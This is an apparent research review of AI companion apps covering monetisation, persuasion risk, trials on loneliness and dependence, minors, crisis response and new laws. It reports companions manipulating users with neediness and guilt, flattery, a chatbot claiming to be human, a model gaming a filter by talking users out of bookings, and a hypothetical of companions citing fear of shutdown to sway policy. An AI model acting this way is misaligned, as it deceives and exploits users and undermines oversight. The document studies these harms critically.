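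3. A promotion in the companion's voice takes what the user said under the rules of friendship and uses it under the rules of the market.
4. The law should therefore keep commercial and non-commercial conversations apart, and forbid undisclosed promotion inside the second kind.

The legal scholar Claire Boine tried Replika in "friendship" mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the character said it missed her and offered her a selfie. The picture was suggestive but blurred, and she would have had to subscribe to see it clearly. Boine was concerned that the app moved from friendship into sex. Figueroa adds that the app presented a sales prompt as affection.

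Purpose matters in this argument as much as technology. Customers would expect a company to read a hotel-booking chatbot's logs to check its accuracy, but the same practice looks very different when the chatbot imitates a dead parent. Figueroa accepts that a single advertisement in a companion chat may do trivial economic harm, but argues that the whole medium is damaged when such advertisements become normal.

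Paying a therapist doesn't entitle the therapist to take money from a drug company for steering the conversation. The same applies to a company whose user downloaded its product and may pay for it every month, though the company might argue that the relationship was commercial from the start. A better objection is that people do mix friendship and selling. Guests at a Tupperware party know that their host gains from what they buy, and most don't feel betrayed.

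The difficult case is a user who asks her AI companion which pillow to buy. She raised the commercial subject herself, but she still expects the opinion of someone on her side. A ban on *undisclosed* promotion would allow a sponsored answer with a label, and labels barely changed what people chose in the book experiment. If she buys the pillow because of her affection for the companion, the influence may still be manipulative even though the company disclosed it.

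### From one shopper to a whole society

Some writers on AI risk worry about more than sales. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued in a piece openly marked as speculation that software for changing minds could harm a society's ability to reason together. Other AI safety researchers extended the argument in 2021, adding companions as a channel that people trust. Put together, it runs like this:

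1. AI can become very good at persuasion before it can do everything else that people do.
2. Companies, governments and ideological movements will have reason to use it.
3. Many people will spend long periods with assistants or companions that they trust.
4. A trusted companion can change its user's views more than an advertisement or a stranger can.
5. Even modest changes, spread across millions of people, will make a society worse at settling disagreements and noticing its mistakes.

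Kokotajlo argued that persuasive AI could arrive before general AI, because persuasion doesn't require general intelligence and software can learn from millions of conversations, while human propagandists had only slow and limited feedback. Experiments support the claim that AI can persuade well, at least in writing, where it now beats champion debaters. A narrow tool can also be cheap. In the 2025 study, a reward model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. The prediction that specialised tools would come first has held up less well, since the best persuaders in 2026 were general models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

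The motive to build persuasive AI is the easiest premise to accept. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and a small fraction of that would fund a lot of research. According to the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. Kokotajlo also expected people to use persuasion tools on themselves, to strengthen beliefs they already hold. Some religious people, for example, would willingly buy a preacher chatbot that strengthened their faith.

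Evolution should have made people hard to sway in brief dealings with strangers, because anyone easy to fool would have lost out. But people do let friends and partners influence them, so an AI companion may persuade them where a stranger would fail. A human persuader is limited by the time it takes to befriend each target, while a company can give every user a companion with unlimited time. If a government proposed a new rule, for example, companions could tell their users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

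In a pessimistic scenario written in 2021, about 30% of young single people would regularly talk to a romantic chatbot within five years, free of charge, while marketers paid for it to promote their brands. Five years later, advertising has reached companion apps, but only about one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for companionship of any kind. Young people use them more, but apparently still far less than in that scenario. Those who do use companions can spend hours a day with them, which gives marketers a way to reach this smaller audience.

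Even Kokotajlo expected slow progress, improving defences and "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning somewhat worse shared reasoning rather than mass insanity. He gave a 5% chance that this problem matters more than the standard problem of aligning AI. The researchers who added companions rated the threat at perhaps a tenth of the risk from AI systems that escape human control. Both Kokotajlo and these researchers thought a small decline could still matter, because a society that argues badly would also deal badly with other dangers, including those from AI.

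### Why persuasion may stay weak

Sceptics reply that fears about persuasion have often been wrong. James Vicary claimed in 1957 that flashing hidden messages at cinema audiences sold more Coca-Cola, and later admitted to inventing the study. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted of swaying voters by their personality type, then conceded that it had not used the method in Donald Trump's campaign. Political advertisements usually have tiny effects. The salesperson's trick of starting with a small request explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in whether people comply.

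The effects of AI persuasion also fade. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the people in their 2026 experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had vanished. Still, it is surprising that any effect lasted that long after a single conversation, which typically took 14 minutes. The researchers detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders.

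Daily conversations might keep the effect from fading, or might wear it out. Research on repeated exposure gives some support to the second possibility, since people's liking for something new tends to peak after ten to twenty exposures and then fall, and advertisements seem to wear out faster than neutral images or words. People also don't always agree with those they are fond of. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes, however, that the qualities that make chatbots useful may also let them bypass the mental checks people use to decide what to believe. Nobody has yet shown that this hypothesis describes months of ordinary use.

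Rival messages limit persuasion too. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots may largely cancel each other out, and voters hear from relatives, newspapers and workmates as well. Most people also won't volunteer for 15 minutes of political argument, which participants in the experiments were paid to sit through. Kokotajlo replies that the tools won't be equally shared, because the largest movements will have the most money and data.

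Companions could weaken this protection for some users. In classic conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone around them did, but only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person dissented. Someone who talks mainly to a single companion, rather than to outspoken friends, may hear no dissent, and the company that controls the companion would face little competition in influencing that person's opinions.

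For now, the sceptics are probably right to doubt extreme cases, such as a chatbot talking a stable person into a serious crime in one evening. They advise worrying less about single conversations and studying the long-term influence of companions, where evidence is scarcest. Participants in the political experiments and the book experiment had only just met their persuaders, and few studies of any kind test persuasion by a companion someone has used for many months.

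A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could have AI companions recommend a randomly chosen charity or book to their regular users, have an unfamiliar chatbot make the same recommendations to similar people, and compare what the two groups did. A companion app could run this as an ordinary A/B test, and outsiders might never see the result.

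## Are users harmed or helped?

A companion app could make its users feel better each evening but lonelier by the end of the year. Studies of these products disagree partly because some measured people after fifteen minutes and others after a month or a year. They also differ in how well they can show that a chatbot caused a change. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which chatbot, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. A survey compares people who chose to use a companion with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

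### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on one of five activities.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
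| Talking to a chatbot posing as a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a person did, but that person was a stranger doing the same paid task online, and a friend might have helped more. People also felt less lonely after using the chatbot than they had predicted. In the paper's other experiments, an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week, and it worked mainly by making people feel heard.

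The groups were small, with between 32 and 58 people in each after exclusions. Of 601 recruits, the researchers excluded 305 who failed a check on whether they had followed the questions, though the results held when these people were included. The researchers also excluded most of the people who were told that the chatbot was human, because they didn't believe it. The short-term relief is still believable, because later trials also found that people's mood improves after a chat, but that doesn't mean they are less lonely the next week.

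### Two weeks to a month

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another texted a chatbot instructed to be a caring friend, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

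UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, put students in a better mood than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. But the students showed less empathy in return when they talked to Sam. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to look after someone else.

The human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before texting. Petrova (2026) also points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. A third of the human pairs swapped contact details at the end, which students couldn't do with Sam. A housebound 80-year-old may have no classmate to text, and UBC's researchers accept that an AI companion might do more for someone like that.

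Another trial of similar length also found no overall effect. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games for 21 days. Chatting with the companion did not change people's loneliness or their relationships with others.

OpenAI and MIT ran a larger trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were in nine groups, each combining one mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one instruction (to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

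These design differences had tiny effects. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people with either voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people with text, after adjusting for how long they talked. People with personal topics finished 0.03 points higher than people who could discuss anything. The expressive voice left people slightly less dependent on the chatbot than text did, so a more human-like design doesn't always produce more dependence.

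The trial's better-known result is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the fall could have been due to the time of year. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, so the results describe people who will keep up a daily task.

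Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day. Character.AI reported an average of two hours, so the trial provides little evidence about how use at that level affects people.

### Liking and wanting

A smoker can crave a cigarette without enjoying it much any more. Psychologists call the pleasure "liking" and the drive to have more "wanting". The two usually rise and fall together, and a gap between them is one warning sign of dependence.

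*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for that gap in 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model's replies were with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warm and confiding, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. By varying the amount, they created five "doses". They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political conversations, and to a model with or without memory.

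Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the study. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (no clear effect) |
| They felt understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
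| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first conversation, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People got used to the warmth and came to like the cold versions more. Over the same month, people felt less understood and sadder at parting, and the sadness grew faster with the warm versions.

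Four weeks of warmth from an AI had no measurable effect on people's emotional health, and the margin of error rules out an effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, didn't clearly change either. People who discussed their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

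Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 release was already a little over halfway from neutral to that peak. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when warmth looks best.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the paper calls a signal of "dependency formation". That label is too strong because everyone went into one of four groups, so a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking could be enough. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The comparison between versions is firmer because participants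 were randomly assigned to them. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who had a warm version and emotional conversations.

### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The trial took AI away from existing users, rather than giving it to new ones, because people who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find.

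The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. The two-week group's general wellbeing and emotional state did not measurably change, and they worked about as many hours as before.

These people were using ChatGPT rather than a companion app, and 84% of them used it most often for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people a little lonelier by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation. This could happen even with a chatbot that isn't designed to seem social, so making chatbots colder would not prevent it.

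The effect is small, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the long-abstinence group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the others, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results. The sample also leaves out people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most attached to it.

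### What would count as dependence?

Sadness at the end of a month-long study is well short of addiction. The psychologist Mark Griffiths listed six components of a behavioural addiction:

- The activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- The person uses it to change their mood.
- They need more of it to get the same effect.
- They feel bad when they can't do it.
- It interferes with the rest of their life.
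- They try to cut down and fail.

The World Health Organization's similar definition of gaming disorder requires loss of control, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite harm, typically over 12 months. None of the trials above lasted long enough to diagnose such a disorder. Kirk and colleagues think displacement, in which a habit crowds out better things, fits their results more closely than addiction does.

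Some people describe their chatbot use as compulsive. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about such use and found three patterns. In "escapist roleplay", people lose themselves in stories. With a "pseudosocial companion", the chatbot takes the place of a friend or partner. In the "epistemic rabbit hole", people endlessly pursue answers. In all three, users get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which is the "genie" of the title. Users also described conflict with other parts of their lives and failed attempts to stop.

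Only the second pattern depends mainly on a relationship. The third could happen with a search tool that never used the word "I". The OpenAI and MIT trial offers a hint of this. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones.

Self-reports like these can show that an experience exists and what it is like. They can also suggest what to test, such as whether people hooked on roleplay do better if they replace it with another hobby. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", which led them to people who already considered themselves addicted. They also can't distinguish a disorder from a temporary problem. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a real condition, because few studies have documented lasting damage to users' work, health or relationships.

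### A year of use

Longer studies have to rely on people who chose to use a companion app, which creates selection bias. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion app, as does a tenth of everyone else. If the app has no effect on loneliness, 56% of its users will be lonely, compared with 12% of non-users. Even if the app cured a fifth of its lonely users, 44% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

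Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions have lower wellbeing. The title suggests that companions may be the cause, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy, isolated people were more likely to seek that support.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), more than 2,000 adults in four countries answered repeated surveys over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation. People who felt less connected to others also later used chatbots more. But the isolation finding came from a single question, and chatbot use predicted no significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were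 small, and cautioned against calling this a spiral because something else in people's lives could be driving both.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied heavier users. It surveyed 1,182 people on Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, a link statistically explained mostly by their spending less time with other people in person. The link was weak, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show which came first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot.

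Displacement still has better support than any other explanation of harm. It appears in both the Character.AI survey and the trial that took ChatGPT away, and the trial is not subject to selection bias. Both effects are small on average, which could mean that most users lose a little or that a few lose a lot.

### What users say they gain

Many users say companion apps help them. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 app-store reviews of Replika and found that almost one in five mentioned loneliness, compared with one in 250 for ChatGPT. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, while the others averaged 4.0. One reviewer of another app wrote, "I just started and I already feel less lonely".

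Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, who came mostly from online communities for people with AI partners. The largest of these communities has more than 75,000 members. Eleven of the interviewees were women, and most were between 35 and 44, which doesn't match the stereotype of a lonely young man. Community members objected to the word "user" because they felt it belittled their relationships. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people value AI companions for emotional support, personal growth and the chance to explore identities outside conventional relationships.

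These accounts come from people who kept using companion apps. Someone who tried one, found it hollow and deleted it is unlikely to join a community about it. Users also can't observe how the same year would have gone without the app, so they can only judge whether it helped by comparing their present lives with their memories of the past.

That is a stronger reason to doubt users' claims about causes than to doubt that they value their companions. People don't expect a novel or a pet to improve their score on a depression scale, and an hour of comfort is worth something even if it has no effect a month later. The trials are evidence against companions as a treatment for loneliness, but much weaker evidence against using them for pleasure, unless that pleasure replaces something better.

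### When the company changes the companion

This kind of comfort depends on a product that its maker can change overnight. Replika users grieved when the company removed erotic features in 2023, though it restored those features for existing users the following month. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back after users protested in August 2025, and withdrew it again in February 2026.

Lee and colleagues began their study because of the August protests. The people they spoke to found changes by technology companies more disruptive than disapproval from friends, family or the public. A new model could answer in a different tone, and a new safety rule could make an AI partner suddenly refuse affection. OpenAI also changed course on sexual content, announcing in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow it for adults who had verified their age, then dropping the plan in March 2026.

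We can't tell from the protests how many people were hurt or for how long, since people who didn't much mind had no reason to post. But Kirk's trial adds experimental evidence that design affects how much people mind losing a chatbot. Participants could also say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, and they were about twice as likely to as people who had talked to it only once.

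People grieve for good relationships as well as bad ones, so grief does not prove that a relationship was bad. It does show how much power the company has. The company can change a companion's character without asking the users who love it, and the more attached they are, the more they will put up with to avoid losing it. According to Shen and colleagues, Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose their characters, their memories and "the love that we shared".

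The same attachment makes it harder for a company to fix a harmful product. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o for flattering users, and some of the people who fought to keep the model may have loved it for that risky quality. When a company lets users become attached to a flawed product, fixing it will hurt some of them and leaving it alone will hurt others.

### Children and teenagers

There is the least evidence about minors, the users people worry about most. The British trial and the OpenAI and MIT trial accepted only adults, and the participants in the student experiment were already at university. The results may not carry over to a 13-year-old, who is still learning how friendships work and may never have disagreed with a friend and made up.

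Most of the existing evidence is about who is drawn to these products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional support. According to the full title of *I am here for you* (2025), chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to adolescents "who are socially and emotionally vulnerable". Common Sense Media similarly found that children who are less happy with their lives are more likely to take their feelings to a chatbot first. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of posts on a Character.AI forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. These users had usually started for emotional support or creative writing, and some became more attached than they wanted to be.

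So the young people most exposed to any harm are probably those it would hurt most. They might also be the ones who could benefit most, and none of these studies can establish whether they are harmed or helped. Ethics committees would rightly hesitate to assign children to a clingy chatbot, but they might allow a trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues, which pays people to stop. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors was another opportunity to study the effects, because many teenagers lost their companions at about the same time for reasons unrelated to their mental health.

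### People in crisis

People with suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a relative. The title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots with such thoughts, suggests that some are afraid of burdening others. A chatbot is available at any hour and can't be worn out. If it lets them talk and steers them towards help, it may save their lives. But in the test that JCOTS cites, companion chatbots responded appropriately to simulated teenagers in crisis less than a quarter of the time.

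*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent a suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts. The same share of millions of users would be many people. But the figure depends on users' beliefs about what would have happened without the app, and the survey had no comparison group.

Current trials are too small to establish whether these products harm users, because they can miss rare but serious harms. Consider a hypothetical companion app that pushes one extra user in 10,000 into a crisis each year. A trial with 2,000 people would probably include no such case, and the app would appear safe. With 12 million users, the same app would cause 1,200 extra crises a year.

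The remaining evidence comes from individual tragedies, some of which have led to lawsuits. If the chat logs survive, they show what the chatbot wrote, whether it ever suggested help, and whether the company's safeguards worked. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, that one case proves it can do so, whatever the average effect in a trial, and is enough to justify fixing it.

A report of a user's suicide can't show how often such deaths happen, and it rarely shows that the person would otherwise have lived. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, roughly 1,080 of an app's 12 million users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have talked to it in their last days. A log in which the chatbot gave someone a method or talked them out of telling their parents is much stronger evidence than the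 fact that they used the app. The same caution applies to stories that a chatbot saved someone's life.

### From design to harm

Most of this research measures whether users are better or worse off but does little to identify which features are responsible. Knox and colleagues try to fill that gap in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). They start with a trait a companion might have, then trace it back to possible causes, such as training for the wrong objective, and forward to possible harms, such as less freedom or poorer relationships with other people. They call these paths speculative and offer each link as something to test. They discuss four traits in detail and another 14 briefly.

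| Trait | How it might cause harm | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship has no natural end | People drift out of human friendships, but a companion is always there, so users may stay after it stops doing them good | None. About a quarter of the Character.AI users reached after a year had stopped using it, so many do leave |
| The company can shut the product down | Users lose someone they love | Partly tested. Users report grief, and a trial found that relationship-seeking design makes parting sadder. No study has measured lasting damage |
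| The companion is anxious about being abandoned | Users give way to its demands and lose some of their freedom | Partly tested. Needy replies delay people who are trying to leave, by less than a minute or so on average. Effects over months are untested |
| The companion makes users feel protective | Users put its supposed needs before their own | Interviews only |

Researchers also need to test the first half of each path, from cause to trait. Until they do, regulators can't know whether to make companions less clingy by changing how companies train them or by changing the characters that people write.

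The last row also has an awkward connection to the student trial. If Li is right that people feel less lonely when they can look after someone, a company could make its companion more effective by giving it needs of its own. A character that asks for comfort after a bad day might then do a lonely person more good than one that only listens, but it would also be harder to leave.

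## Which rules and designs would change the incentive?

A company will keep a needy character as long as the neediness makes money. In the toy example of a $10 subscription, attachment that cut monthly churn from 20% to 15% made each subscriber worth $10 more. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by banning the tactic that creates the attachment, limiting what a company may earn from an attached user, or setting a fine larger than the gain. An on-screen notice reduces the company's earnings only if users read it and leave sooner.

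### Notices and break reminders

American states began by requiring notices. New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires the company that provides a companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The company must do this at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) also requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

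California's first companion law, SB 243, followed on January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must always disclose this, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions. Every operator must publish a suicide-prevention protocol and, from July 1, 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

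In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement applies from August 2, 2026. China's rules on humanlike services have been in force since July 15, 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that they require a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use and a pop-up when a user shows signs of dependence.

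The American reminders appear only after three hours of use. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day, so a typical user would not see one even if they spent all of that time in one sitting.

Another problem with the notices is that most users already know the chatbot is an AI. Everyone in the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues knew this, and the warmer versions still seemed more human. In the book-shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose. A break reminder might work differently, because it interrupts a habit instead of correcting a belief. But none of the month-long trials, which varied warmth, voice and topic, tested a reminder, so its effect on attachment or use remains unknown. Much would also depend on the design, since ChatGPT's own break message, with its large "keep chatting" button, would probably satisfy a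 law that required only a message.

A reminder that worked would affect companies unequally. A company funded by advertising would lose revenue from the next few ads, while one that charges a flat subscription would save on computing and lose no revenue unless the user also cancelled.

Notices are more useful against plain deception, such as when a Meta chatbot told a 76-year-old man it was a real woman. The crisis protocols may do more good than any of the notices. Companion chatbots did badly in the test with simulated teenagers in crisis, and a company can fix that without changing how it makes money.

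### Bans on particular tactics

Two newer laws regulate what a chatbot may write to a child. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. From July 1, 2027, operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the 14 kinds of behaviour listed in the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the second law on October 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids 12 "unsafe" features for users under 18.

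No court has applied either law yet, so the table is an interpretation of their wording. The first two lines come from the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| What a chatbot might write to a minor | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | Probably barred, as discouraging a break | Barred, as an emotional appeal |
| "You're leaving already?" | Probably barred, as discouraging a break | Unclear |
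| "One more thing before you go" | Unclear | Unclear |
| "I'm scared of forgetting you, please upgrade" | Barred, as a purchase presented as necessary to the relationship | Barred, as an emotional appeal |
| "You did nothing wrong", after a quarrel the user started | Barred only if it counts as excessive praise or flattery | Barred if it counts as sycophancy |

The line that kept people talking longest in the experiments, a hint about one more thing, is the only one that fits neither list well. Flattery is also hard to regulate under California's wording, because people often mistake a chatbot's agreement for an impartial opinion and may not see it as praise.

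New York's list is the broader of the two because it also covers a chatbot's "personal opinions", unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and any suggestion of a personal or professional relationship. Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are vague, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends". For example, a homework chatbot that rates one essay draft above another has arguably expressed a personal opinion.

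A deeper weakness of banning specific tactics is that a product still trained for engagement could learn others. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, a product barred from pleading with a child to stay could learn an equally effective tactic that isn't on the list.

China's rules also prohibit providers from making the replacement of social contact, control of users' psychology or inducement of dependence an aim of the service, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Providers may not generate content that panders to users excessively or damages their real relationships. Companies are unlikely to put a prohibited aim in writing, but a company that uses a reward model has to choose a label for the model to predict, and an inspector could ask to see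 it. A model trained to predict whether users write back after saying goodbye would be fairly good evidence of such an aim. New York comes close to this by banning outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails, but an app with weak guardrails could easily comply.

The EU's ban protects adults too. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An extra minute of conversation after a goodbye would be very unlikely to meet that threshold, but months of dependence might. The word "purposefully" could also make the ban on manipulation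 hard to apply when a system learned the tactic in training and nobody planned it.

The new American bans don't cover adults, who make up most of the market. Attorneys general counted about a tenth of the 21 million American accounts in the sale of Character.AI as belonging to minors. Some children will have claimed to be older, but even if the true share were twice as high, the company could still use these tactics on four-fifths of those accounts.

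### Age checks and limits on use

From January 1, 2027, SB 1119 requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how age checks will work. A phone's operating system will collect the owner's age when they set up an account and pass each app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Someone who uses a chatbot through a web browser sends no such signal, and typing in a birthday will not be enough. For these users, California's attorney general has proposed allowing facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else.

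Operators that admit children must then apply four default settings from July 2027:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- A child can chat for at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent can change these settings, which stay on if no parent links an account. The rules are somewhat looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may return to a stored conversation as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them.

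These defaults affect earnings far more than a notice does, though the time limits may matter least. Based on Character.AI's figures for 2026, an extra hour of use by a free user cost the company more than it earned, so a daily limit would have saved it money. Memory and notifications bring people back and make a companion hard to replace. Without them, a company gains much less from a child's attachment.

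The change from one California law, SB 243, to another, SB 1119, may leave a gap in the special duties towards known minors. SB 1119 deletes those duties from SB 243 and sets no later date for the deletion, so they appear to end on January 1, 2027. Their replacements begin six months later.

China goes further and bars virtual romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). A ban on a type of product is easier to enforce than a ban on a tone of voice, because the company usually advertises what the character is.

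Italy acted against a companion app before any of these laws existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no working age check. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for breaches of European privacy law, including using people's data without a valid legal basis. The authority relied on data rules because it had no law on emotional design to apply.

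### Limits on data and advertising

A company has less reason to coax secrets out of users if it can't sell that information or use it to target advertisements. From July 2027, SB 1119 will forbid operators from selling personal information they collect from a child through the chatbot. They may use or share it only for a few purposes, such as providing the service, keeping users safe and complying with the law. The ban on sales would make it harder to repeat the attempted transfer of children's chats in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

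Under the advertising rules, an operator may not target ads using what it knows about a child personally, or track the child across other companies' sites to do so. It may still show labelled ads based on the child's age, rough location, device, and any interest in goods or services that comes up in the session. A 14-year-old who mentions running shoes can get an ad for them, but one who mentions feeling ugly should not get an ad for diet pills. Each ad may earn less without a personal profile, but longer conversations still have room for more ads, so the company has a reason to prolong them unless advertising inside companion chats is banned.

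In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. It also asked how they test for harm to children and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If it publishes the answers, they could show whether the other companies' finances resemble Character.AI's and which companies train on engagement.

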